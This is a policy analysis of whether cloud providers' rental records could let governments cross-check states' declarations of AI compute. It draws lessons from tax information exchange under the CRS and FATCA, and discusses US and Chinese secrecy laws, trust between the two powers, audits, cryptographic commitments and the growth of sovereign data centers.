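Under the CRS, a bank must classify a company that opens an account as active or passive. A company is active if less than half of its income comes from passive sources, such as interest, dividends and rents, and less than half of its assets are held to produce such income. Any other company that isn't itself a financial institution is passive. The bank must identify the people who control a passive company, but not those who control an active one. The company declares which group it belongs to, and the bank's staff check the answer against what they know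 of the company's business.

The EU Tax Observatory's *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (2025) collected statistics on the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) from 16 countries. According to Parrinello's summary of the results, companies and other legal entities held only 3% of the accounts but 48% of the wealth, and active companies held about half of that 48%.

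Tax authorities in the sample could match between 82% and 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer. In Denmark and Great Britain, they could match only 60% of the passive entities to their true owners.

The bank rules would not identify a customer's parent company if cloud providers copied them unchanged. Spring, the Singapore firm through which ByteDance rents chips in Norway, would count as active if it earns its money from business rather than investments, so a bank would not have to identify who controls it. If Spring were passive, the bank would record only the individuals who control it, as providers would have done under the 2024 US proposal. Providers would have to ask every large corporate customer to name its parent company, whether the customer is active or passive.

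That question may be easier than the one banks have to answer. A shell company often exists to hide one person, while a firm that rents thousands of chips usually belongs to a group with published accounts, engineers and products. The 60% figure is a warning about owners who want to stay hidden, but it is a poor forecast of how often providers would fail.

### The Danish audit experiment

The best evidence that third-party reports reduce evasion comes from domestic taxes. Danish employers and banks report most of people's income directly to the tax authority. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues had the authority thoroughly audit a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The auditors found that taxpayers had understated income covered by third-party reports by well under 1%, and income they alone reported by around 40%.

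The next year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. Recipients declared more self-reported income, but the letters did not change how much they declared of the income that third parties had already reported, presumably because they were already declaring almost all of it.

Taxpayers were chosen for audit at random, but whether a third party reported their income depended on the type of income. Wages have third-party reports, but much self-employment income does not, and a plumber's cash would be easier to hide than a salary under any rules. So the reports probably don't explain the whole gap, though it is hard to see what else could explain most of one that large.

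A Danish employer also has a reason to report wages in full, because it deducts them from its own taxable profit. A cloud provider has no such reason to report a foreign customer, and a bank with foreign clients is in much the same position. The offshore evidence is therefore more relevant to compute than the Danish evidence.

### What happened to offshore money

In the early studies, researchers had no data on individual accounts. They used quarterly totals of the bank deposits that residents of one country hold in another, and looked for changes after a tax haven agreed to share information.

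Menkhoff and Miethe (2017), in *Tax Evasion in New Disguise*, studied 1,397 pairs of countries from 2003 to 2017. When a haven signed a treaty to provide information on request, deposits there fell by 27.5%. But the effect wore off, and treaties signed after 2010 did not reduce deposits. Automatic exchange of information had a similar effect at first. Menkhoff and Miethe found no evidence that the owners had begun to declare their money, and concluded that they had found new ways to hide it.

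Casi and colleagues compared deposits in havens with deposits elsewhere from late 2014 to September 2017. After a haven passed its CRS law, deposits there fell by 11.9% relative to other countries, or about $46 billion. Once the CRS was in effect, deposits in the United States were 10.9% higher relative to other non-haven countries, or about $60 billion. The published article gives slightly lower figures, about $45 billion and $55 billion.

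Some of the money probably moved from the havens to the US, but the data are national totals and can't be used to trace one person's money from a haven to the US. At least some of the American increase came from elsewhere, because it is larger than the fall in the havens. The first exchange of CRS reports took place in September 2017, so both studies mostly measure how people reacted to the prospect of being reported.

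Later work with tax records is more encouraging. Researchers at the EU Tax Observatory used Danish tax administration data to estimate that automatic exchange had closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Parrinello notes that offshore wealth has not fallen, so the main change is that owners now declare it or the authorities can see it. The OECD, however, cites research that found a 20% fall in financial investments in international financial centers, perhaps because that research measured a narrower set of assets. The 70% estimate matters more to a tax authority, since keeping money abroad is legal as long as the owner pays tax on the income.

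The Danish figure is probably near the upper end of what a country can expect. Denmark has a capable tax administration, and Parrinello doubts that every country will do as well. Havens report about 40% less wealth under the CRS than the Observatory estimates they hold. Parrinello also cites a 2023 study which found that the CRS increased the money returning home by up to 73% when havens enforced it strictly and had no effect when they did not.

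The OECD counts over €135 billion in tax, interest and penalties from voluntary disclosure programs and other offshore investigations since countries committed to the standard. Some taxpayers evidently preferred to come forward before a bank reported them. A compute agreement could use the same incentive by giving states a year or two to correct earlier declarations without penalty.

### Four ways around the reports

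The United States is the largest country outside the CRS. Other people have moved their money into assets that the CRS doesn't cover. According to Parrinello, about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, roughly $45 billion, went into British real estate. Casi and colleagues note that after FATCA, Americans also put more money into real estate and art, and more of them gave up their citizenship.

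Governments have been slow to close the real estate gap. Mondaq's *OECD To Extend Automatic Exchange Of Information On Overseas Real Estate* reports that 26 jurisdictions have signed an agreement to exchange information on property, starting in 2029. Parrinello gives a higher number of committed countries and a start in 2028. On either date, the gap will have been open for more than ten years, which is longer than it takes AI chips to become obsolete.

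A third method is to change the country that receives the report. Some states sell citizenship for as little as $100,000, and a buyer can use the new passport to persuade a bank to send its report there. Deposits in tax havens from these countries rose by about 50% after the sales began, which suggests that some buyers were more interested in redirecting their bank reports than in moving.

The fourth involves the firms that do the reporting. Parrinello describes a study of leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man. The bank did not have to report 81% of the money that residents of CRS countries held there, because the rules let it leave the reporting to funds, trust companies and wealth managers. Clients controlled some of these firms, so they were in effect reporting on themselves.

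Each method has a likely counterpart in compute:

| Way around the CRS | Counterpart in compute |
|---|---|
| Move money to a country outside the system | Rent from a provider, or in a state, outside the agreement |
| Buy assets that banks don't report | Use a managed platform if only IaaS counts |
| Acquire a second citizenship | Move the parent company's headquarters |
| Let a firm that the client controls do the reporting | Rent through a reseller that the customer controls |

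A compute agreement could deal with the last problem by making the company that runs the chips responsible for the whole report, including the information it needs from resellers. Parrinello recommends the equivalent for banks.

Computing work is harder to move than money. A deposit can move to Miami in seconds, but ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia need about 70 megawatts of power, which few places can supply at short notice. A gap in the rules would therefore attract cloud customers more slowly than it would attract depositors. But it would also encourage the construction of data centers in states outside the agreement, and those would remain for years.

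### What would carry over to compute?

Cloud providers have a clear advantage over banks because they would report on far fewer customers. King's ceiling of 9 million H100-equivalents for rent would be enough for at most about 12,000 customers at the 750-chip threshold of the November 2026 rule, while the CRS covers 171 million accounts. A provider can spend days looking into each customer above the threshold, but a bank can't do that for every foreign account holder. Providers and banks both start from records they already keep.

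US participation would matter much more for AI compute than it does in taxation. The CRS has worked reasonably well without the US because most tax havens joined. But American providers hold most of the world's advanced AI compute, so an agreement without them would lack most of the records.

FATCA also shows how one country's demands can grow into an international system. The US used access to American payments to make foreign banks identify their customers, and other governments then wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. The November 2026 rule similarly uses access to American chips. But a Chinese company may lose access to the chips it rents under this rule, whereas FATCA lets Americans keep their foreign accounts.

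Bank reports arrive slowly. Information about 2025 reaches other governments in September 2026. If cloud providers reported on the same schedule, governments would learn about a training run that ended in March 2025 18 months after it finished. That delay would be acceptable for checking an annual declaration, but the information would arrive too late to stop a run in progress.

A tax authority can also accept a success rate that might be too low for an arms-control agreement. If reporting led state B in the invented example to declare 70% of the 18,000 H100-equivalents it was hiding, 5,400 would stay hidden, about seven times the threshold in the November rule.

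The biggest difference is that compute reports would check a government rather than a taxpayer. Under the CRS, a report about a Danish taxpayer goes to Denmark, which wants to collect the tax and can audit, fine or prosecute. If compute reports took the same route, a report about B's companies would go to B's government, whose own declaration is in question. An honest government might welcome the report, since it may not know how much compute its companies rent abroad, but a dishonest one would ignore it.

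Another state or an international body would therefore have to receive the reports. The tax system offers no model for this. Parrinello points out that only the two countries exchanging information see it, and that the rules restrict its use to tax purposes. The recipient also could not settle a mismatch as Denmark does, by demanding bank statements from the taxpayer and going to court if necessary.

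A tax haven that enforces reporting rules loosely may keep more bank clients, so its government has a reason to report too little but not too much. Switzerland has nothing to gain from inventing an account for a Danish taxpayer, who could ask the bank to correct the mistake. But a cloud provider's home state might gain from exaggerating how much compute a rival state's companies rent, for instance to justify tighter export controls.

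## Could rival AI powers exchange cloud records and believe them?

The US and China could lawfully exchange figures on each other's cloud customers if both governments wanted to, because each can lift its own secrecy rules. It would be harder for them to believe the figures. American providers hold plenty of evidence about Chinese companies, but Chinese providers probably hold very little about American ones, so China would have to check the United States mostly with American records. Some designs would reduce the trust required, but nobody is known to have built one for cloud records.

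### Secrecy and blocking laws

| Law | What it restricts | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| US Export Control Reform Act, section 1761(h) | Disclosure of what companies submit under export controls | A decision by the Commerce Secretary, or an act of Congress |
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts and law enforcement | Approval by Chinese authorities, probably under a treaty |
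| China's Decrees 834 and 835 | Collecting supply-chain information in China, and obeying foreign measures that Beijing rejects | An exemption or a new decree |
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU | An international agreement or, in some cases, a foreign order that meets set conditions |
| Data-protection law | Transfers of data about individuals | Mostly unnecessary if the records leave individuals out |

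The American clause, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, covers license applications, reports that companies must file, and information that the government obtains or provides under an international agreement. Officials must withhold all of this from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

It is less clear whether a confidential transfer to Beijing would count as public disclosure. The clause provides for sharing with Congress and other federal agencies but not with foreign governments. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that, under an earlier law, Commerce could give information to American law enforcement and intelligence agencies without a national-interest decision. That reasoning doesn't obviously extend to China, so a cautious official would ask the Secretary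 first.

Congress could settle the matter. A separate confidentiality clause in the U.S. Code already allows some national security information to be shared with the governments of allies and partners, but that excludes China. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because China belongs to it. Title 22 of the U.S. Code exempts American companies' confidential data from freedom-of-information requests, but requires the government to give the data to the treaty's Technical Secretariat or to other member states where the convention requires it. An official who willfully leaks the data can be imprisoned for up to five years.

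Even with such a law, China could not be sure the US would keep sending the figures. US law on sending energy companies' data to the International Energy Agency lets the President stop a transfer that conflicts with national security, according to the text on govinfo. Congress would probably want a law on cloud records to include the same power.

Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) forbids organizations to give data stored in the country to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. A company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000, and can lose its business license. The authorities handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of "equality and reciprocity." Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, reads the article as requiring approval when there is no treaty, agreement or reciprocity. The text seems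 to require approval in every case, but Beijing would presumably grant it if it had signed a treaty on compute.

The article has two gaps. An international body that only adds up chips is arguably neither a court nor a law enforcement agency, so the article may not cover it, though few Chinese providers would rely on that argument without first asking the authorities. The article also covers only data stored in China, so it may not apply to billing records that Alibaba keeps in Singapore. Data stored in Hong Kong is probably outside it too, since the phrase for "within the PRC" means the mainland, according to a CSET translator's note on another Chinese law.

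Two Chinese decrees issued in April 2026 go further. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), Decree 834 restricts foreign entities in China from collecting information on supply chains. An American provider that sent investigators to Beijing to find out who owns a customer might violate it. Decree 835 lets the Justice Ministry forbid companies from complying with foreign measures that China considers improper. It also claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" to China. Many of the terms are still undefined.

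Beijing could use Decree 835 against the US rule of November 2026, which requires chip sellers to ask data centers who owns their customers. A Chinese provider in Malaysia could then have to choose between Chinese penalties for answering and losing its chip supply for refusing. There is no public sign that Beijing has used the decree this way, but Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes a first blocking order against US sanctions.

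The EU matters because American and Chinese companies both rent and run data centers there. Article 32 of its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if access would conflict with European or national law. An American or Chinese order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system at least requires the order to be specific and proportionate and lets the provider object in court. Article 32 was written mainly with customers' data in mind, so it may not cover a provider's own invoices. An agreement between the EU and the body collecting the records would remove that uncertainty.

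Data-protection law is the easiest of these obstacles to avoid. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only data about people, such as the name of the employee who signed a contract or the home address of a beneficial owner, so it doesn't apply to the number of chips a company rents. A treaty could authorize the transfer of personal data, but the EU's top court might strike it down, as it has twice done with arrangements for sending such data to the US. China's Personal Information Protection Law also restricts these transfers. It would be simpler to leave out the personal fields and the records of the few individuals who rent accelerators in their own names.

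### Why each side would doubt the other's records

Suppose American providers report that Chinese companies rent 30,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, and China has declared 12,000. Chinese officials could point out that US export-control law lets the government inspect the providers' records, demand copies and subpoena witnesses. These powers don't include changing the records, but Beijing can't observe what happens between a provider and the Commerce Department, and Washington has a motive to exaggerate.

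The November rule makes the records even harder for China to accept. In *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction." If China treated information collected under the rule as good evidence, it would come close to accepting the rule itself.

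This objection is politically strong, but weaker as a reason to think the figures are too high. If anything, the rule encourages providers to underreport. To claim the figures are too high, China would have to argue that the US government had added the missing chips itself, or that a provider had some reason to incriminate itself.

Washington would have similar doubts about Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent. Article 35 of China's Data Security Law obliges companies to cooperate when the security services need data, and a company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. The American power to demand records is similar on paper, but an American company can fight an order in court and sometimes win, while a Chinese company has little chance of resisting the security services. Chinese officials may not find the American courts very reassuring.

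The US government has also blacklisted some of the companies whose records it would have to trust. Huawei has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019, and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex was added in November 2026. It would be awkward for the department to accept Alibaba's customer list as evidence a few months later.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that a government and all its domestic companies may act together to deceive the other side. On that assumption, Alibaba's records about ByteDance add nothing to China's own declaration, and the same is true of Microsoft's records about OpenAI and the American declaration.

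### How hard is it to falsify a rental?

The best reply to these doubts is that a rental leaves traces in many places, and a falsifier has to make them all agree. Suppose a Chinese provider wants to hide that it rented 10,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company for a year. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental's 87.6 million chip-hours would bring in about $175 million. The provider would have to keep that revenue out of its invoices, bank statements, tax returns and published accounts, and the customer would have to remove the same amount from its costs. The chips would also use up to 61,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, not counting cooling, and a Malaysian utility would have a record of it.

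An invented rental is also hard to support. If an American provider falsely claimed that Alibaba was renting 18,000 chips, Alibaba's books would show no matching payments. Washington might not believe the books, but an honest Chinese government could check them, confirm that the claim was false, and ask a third party to examine the provider's bank statements.

Falsifying the customer's name is much easier than falsifying the amount of compute, because the provider can record the tenant as, for example, a Singaporean firm without changing its figures for revenue, electricity or chips. The falsifier needs only a company in Singapore with a bank account and somebody to pay its bills.

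Location also matters. A Chinese government determined to deceive could make the records of the bank, tax office and utility agree for a data center in China, but those institutions don't answer to Beijing in Malaysia. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about American records of rentals in Virginia, although the US has less direct control over its banks and utilities. The argument from cost is therefore strongest for data centers in third countries, where the cross-check is also most needed.

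Rival powers could believe each other's cloud records only if someone could examine the bank statements and electricity bills behind them, because a provider that hands over only a spreadsheet can put any number in it.

### What each side would learn

No provider is known to publish how many customers from each foreign country rent its AI chips. American providers dominate the market, though, so it is clear enough that they hold more records of Chinese customers than Chinese providers hold of American ones. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also sell cloud services abroad, but an American AI developer has little reason to use them when it can rent better chips at home.

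| Rental | Who holds the record | Independent of the user's government? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, American provider | US firm | Yes |
| Chinese company, Chinese provider abroad | Chinese firm | No |
| Chinese company, third-country provider | Firms such as Aolani and Nscale | Usually |
| American company, American provider abroad | US firm | No |
| American company, Chinese provider | Chinese firm | Yes, but there are probably few such rentals |
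| American company, third-country provider | Firms such as Nscale | Usually |

If the US and China each handed over their cloud providers' records of the other's companies, the US would give much more than it got. But it would lose little, because China would mostly learn what Chinese companies were renting, which it could have asked those companies directly. China would still have almost nothing with which to check the US declaration, even though the US could already use its own providers' records to check China's.

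The exchange would be incomplete for the US too. None of the four large Chinese leases documented so far names an American provider, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would not oblige the Singaporean, British and Japanese firms involved to report. Third-country providers are also China's best source on American compute, since some, such as Nscale, serve American companies. Both powers would therefore benefit from including Britain, Japan and Singapore in the agreement.

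The US could make the exchange fairer by adding records of its own companies' compute use abroad. It has begun to collect part of this information, because the November rule attaches a reporting requirement to its exemption for American companies in five countries, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Commerce could give China the total reported chip shipments for each country, but these totals would leave out older chips and would not show who rented the new ones.

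China would have no reason to trust that total. It could ask Malaysia to compare the figure with import records, which is one reason to include the host state in any exchange. The Commerce Secretary would also have to decide that releasing the total was in the national interest. That seems possible for a national total, since American companies already announce many of their data centers. A list of sites, customers and dates would be harder to justify releasing, because it could reveal when an American AI lab was preparing a large training run or which data centers the armed forces depended on.

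China has its own reason for caution, because if Beijing declared every foreign rental, the Commerce Department could look up the providers and cut off their chips. Harack and colleagues observe that agreements to share knowledge depend on whether the recipient can credibly show that it won't use it against the sender. China would therefore want a promise that the figures would be used only for the comparison. But as long as the November rule requires licenses for the same rentals, keeping that promise would require the US government to ignore evidence that its own rule had been broken, and Congress would be unlikely to allow that.

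### The US–China dialogue

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two governments could use it to discuss exchanging cloud records, but there is no sign that they have done so. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thought that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Cloud records are closely related to export controls, so they might be left out for the same reason.

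The formal announcement came after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' texts. They are nearly the same, except that the American version calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese version calls them the AI Dialogue. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November (the American text says "by November") and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions compute, chips or verification. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

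An exchange of records would fit the general terms China has set out for its AI dialogue with the US. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Guo described the dialogue as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance. An international body that collected figures from both sides would fit those terms better than a file compiled by the US Commerce Department. But Trump has said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

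In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had established the AI dialogue with China and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in response, saying the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

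Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. Bessent said afterwards the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

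By early December there was no clear public report that the dialogue's November session had taken place, but other contacts have continued. Military officials from both countries met twice in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to create a system for notifying each other of incidents rather than comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. But an incident channel would need some of the same arrangements as the cross-check. Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents,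 and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also thinks how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. If the channel worked, a proposal to exchange national totals of rented compute would seem less strange than it does now.

### An international body that sees only totals

Such a body would receive one figure from each provider for each pair of host and customer states, such as the chip-hours that Chinese companies used in Malaysia in 2026. It would add up the providers' figures and compare the total with the declarations. It would not need to know which companies were involved.

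A country's total would still reveal individual customers' leases in places where it has very few customers. If ByteDance were the only Chinese customer in Norway, China's total there would be ByteDance's lease. Statistical agencies avoid this by withholding figures that rest on only one or two companies. The body releasing the totals could likewise withhold the Norwegian figure and release a total for Europe.

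Providers could also hide their individual figures from the body. Suppose three providers rent 15,000, 9,000 and 6,000 chips to Chinese companies. Each splits its figure into two random parts and sends one part to a computer run by the US and the other to a computer run by China:

| Provider | Part sent to the US | Part sent to China | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71,000 | −56,000 | 15,000 |
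| Second | −20,000 | 29,000 | 9,000 |
| Third | 43,000 | −37,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 94,000 | −64,000 | 30,000 |

The two governments exchange only their totals, which add up to 30,000. A real system would choose the parts from a much larger range, so that the data on either computer would reveal nothing about a single provider. The system would fail if the two operators pooled their data, so rival powers are a good choice because they are unlikely to cooperate in this way.

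Outside AI, employers in Boston have used a version of this technique to study pay gaps without showing anyone their payrolls. International bodies also handle companies' sensitive data, as one does under the chemical weapons treaty. Nobody has combined the technique with such a body for cloud records. Summing the figures in secret would also make false ones harder to find, because no one could see which provider had supplied them.

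### Outside auditors

An auditor could check a provider's figure against its contracts and bank statements and tell the other side only whether the figure was right. Large cloud companies already have financial auditors, who check much of the same paperwork, but these auditors don't normally certify how many chips went to customers from each country. Avellar and Grunewald's export-control audits would come closer to doing that, but they are still a proposal.

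Audit inspections offer a precedent for getting past Chinese secrecy laws. For years Beijing kept American inspectors from examining the work of the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2022, when those companies faced removal from the exchanges, it agreed to let the inspectors examine audit papers in Hong Kong, and they then reported that they had full access. The barrier was a political decision that Beijing changed under enough pressure.

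The choice of auditor would be contentious because a Chinese accounting firm is subject to the same government as Alibaba, and an American one to the same government as Microsoft. Each provider could have two auditors, one acceptable to each side, or a single auditor from a country that both accept. Cankaya recommends inspection teams of people with diverse backgrounds who watch each other, and the same idea would work for accountants. These arrangements would cost more, but auditing a few dozen large providers would cover most of the chips.

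### Commitments with random checks

A provider could also be prevented from rewriting its records after a dispute begins. The method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. For rental records it would work like this:

1. At the end of each month, the provider adds a secret random number to each record and calculates the fingerprint. Without the random number, somebody could guess likely customers and chip counts until one matched.
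2. It signs and time-stamps the fingerprints and sends them to the other side, but keeps the records.
3. Months later, the other side picks some records at random, and the provider shows them to an auditor.
4. The auditor recalculates the fingerprints and compares the records with invoices, payments and electricity bills.

If a share f of the records is false and the auditor opens k of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is about

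P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of the records were false, checking 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. But a large rental can be a single record among thousands, and random checks would probably miss it.

Sampling chips would work better than sampling records. An auditor could take random serial numbers from the host state's inventory and ask who had each chip on a random date. In the invented example, 18,000 of the 100,000 chips in state A serve users that B has not declared. If the providers had recorded those chips under false names, 20 checks would have a 98% chance of picking at least one of them. The checks could also expose missing records, because the auditor might pick a chip that has none. The auditor would still have to recognize a false name, so 98% is an upper limit on the chance of catching the providers.

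Cankaya argues that a cheat who must stay hidden is much easier to deter than an open attacker, because one failure is enough to expose him. The argument is persuasive here because a cheating state has to keep its false records consistent for years without knowing which chip the auditor will ask about.

A provider can commit to a false record in January and produce the same record in June, so a commitment doesn't prove that a record is true. But it forces the provider to choose its figures before it knows what the other evidence will show. States should therefore commit to their declarations at the same time, before anyone opens the providers' figures, so that no state can wait for the total and then declare whatever fits.

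A provider could apply everyday tools such as hashes, digital signatures and time stamps to its billing records without new hardware. Cankaya's own system is much more ambitious and exists only as a draft. It would commit to evidence of every piece of work the chips do, captured by devices on the data center's network. He doubts that totals, such as the number of operations used for training, are enough to stop covert AI development, and rental totals are even less detailed.

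### Disclosure only when the figures disagree

The last design would keep nearly everything secret as long as the figures matched. The body would first compare B's declaration with the providers' total and announce only whether they were within, say, 10% of each other. If they were not, it would ask for totals by host state, then by provider, and finally have an auditor examine the largest contracts where the gap appeared. An honest state with good records would rarely face the later stages.

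The first stage is technically feasible because cryptographers have long known how to compare two secret numbers without revealing either. The later stages are still only proposals, and they depend mostly on negotiation. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on steps for deciding whether a discrepancy is a technical error or deliberate cheating. Without such steps, a state that cheats could explain away every discrepancy as an error, and a nervous rival might treat every real error as cheating. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous evidence.

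If B could revise its declaration as often as it liked, it could also use the yes-or-no answers to learn roughly what the providers had reported, by trying 12,000, then 20,000, then 28,000. It should therefore get only one attempt per period. The 10% margin is another weakness, because a state that knew the true total was 30,000 could declare 27,000 every year and still pass. The margin would need to shrink as both sides got used to the definitions.

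## Does the check weaken as states build their own AI data centers?

Even if rival powers exchanged cloud records and trusted them, the records would cover only rented chips. A company that runs its own chips in its own building has no provider to bill it, so a state that moves its AI work from rented servers to its own data centers removes that work from the check. Many governments want to own more data centers because they fear being cut off. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) points out that US export controls temporarily forced the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models.

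Cloud providers' records would cover less of a state's AI compute if the state rented a smaller share of it, but there is little evidence so far that the rented share is falling. Foreign companies also own, run or rent much of the compute that governments call sovereign.

### The coverage ratio

Let R be the capacity that a state's companies rent and O the capacity they own. Rental records then cover

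R / (R + O)

of what the state's companies use. Suppose two invented states each rent 30,000 H100-equivalents abroad and triple what they own:

| | Rented | Owned | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B, before | 30,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| State B, after | 30,000 | 120,000 | 20% |
| State D, before | 30,000 | 400,000 | 7% |
| State D, after | 30,000 | 1,200,000 | 2.4% |

Neither state has removed any evidence, and the providers' records would still show if B had left rented chips out of its declaration. But when the records match the declaration, an inspector has now confirmed only a fifth of B's compute. A 10% error in the count of B's owned chips would be 12,000 chips, as many as B declares renting. The same error for D would be 120,000 chips, four times the number it rents, so even perfect rental records would hardly improve an estimate of D's total.

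B could also replace its rented chips instead of adding to them. If it installed 30,000 more at home and ended its leases in A, coverage would fall to zero. The providers in A would still have a record of the leases ending, which would give an inspector a reason to ask where the work had gone.

The ratio overstates how well the check works on a state whose companies rent mostly from domestic providers. Those rentals count toward R, but the providers answer to the same government as their customers, so their records add little independent evidence.

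### Is the rented share falling?

No public data series measures the share of AI compute that companies rent across borders. Epoch AI, which publishes some of the most detailed data on who owns AI chips, assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it and doesn't track which country the chip is in. If Amazon rents a chip in Virginia to a German company, the data therefore count it the same way as a chip Amazon uses itself. Newer estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cover use, but only by five American-owned developers.

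The indirect evidence for 2024 and 2025 mostly goes against the objection. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. If other states had been quickly replacing rented compute with their own data centers, that share should have fallen. The share is an imperfect measure of renting, though, because Meta has no cloud division and Google uses many of its chips for its own products.

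Governments and universities have also come to own a smaller share of total AI supercomputer performance, and companies a larger one, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which examined 500 systems built from 2019 to 2025. The performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, so a government that doubled the performance of its new systems every year would still have fallen behind.

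NVIDIA uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing investments that governments outside the US support or facilitate in their national interest. Such investments accounted for around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but companies appear to own most of the chips, and many of those companies rent them out.

The Institute for Progress forecast that the rented share of China's AI compute would rise by the end of 2027, but it made this forecast before the November 2026 rule.

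Other signs suggest the check may weaken. Deloitte, the consultancy, expects governments and companies to put more than $100 billion into sovereign compute in 2026, and the share of AI compute run by firms from outside the US and China to rise from 10% to 20% by 2030. It advises clients on such projects, so it may be optimistic about them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, but both are reportedly interested in investing in their own, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. Owning more of their compute would lower the coverage ratio for the United States even without a sovereign program.

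So coverage may well fall in the late 2020s, but nobody has yet shown that it has begun to.

### What states are building

The announcements are enormous, while the capacity known to be running is much smaller.

In the Gulf, the largest project is Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed it in November 2026 as under construction, with no chips running. It projected 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026, then 1 gigawatt and about 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The December date is an extrapolation from satellite images taken a year earlier. (Epoch AI compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, so its equivalents can differ somewhat from those based on TPP.)

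Figures for the UAE's chip supply are also easy to misread. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* puts the supply at up to 500,000 NVIDIA chips a year, while Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000. The larger number presumably covers every company on the 5-gigawatt campus.

According to Perera's *The Sovereign AI Stack*, Saudi Arabia's Humain has announced up to 500 megawatts of data center capacity, with several hundred thousand NVIDIA chips over five years. The first phase has 18,000 GB300s. If each GB300 counts as one B200, that equals about 41,000 H100s, half the size of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

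The EU has set aside €1.5 billion for seven "AI factories", according to *European Digital Sovereignty*, an essay on American cloud companies' response to Europe's plans. In 2025 the European Commission also proposed up to five AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That February, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI infrastructure, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the UAE for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt.

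NVIDIA announced in October 2025 that South Korea's government and companies would install more than 260,000 of its chips, including up to 50,000 for the government's program. AIST, a public research institute in Japan, has run a system with 6,128 H200s since January 2025.

India instead helps users rent computing capacity from private providers. Its government said in 2025 that these providers had made more than 38,000 accelerators available under the IndiaAI Mission, and the Ada Lovelace Institute lists the program's compute vouchers among policies that help users pay for commercial capacity. An Indian company that uses a voucher is still a cloud customer, so its provider has rental records that might not exist if the company used a state data center.

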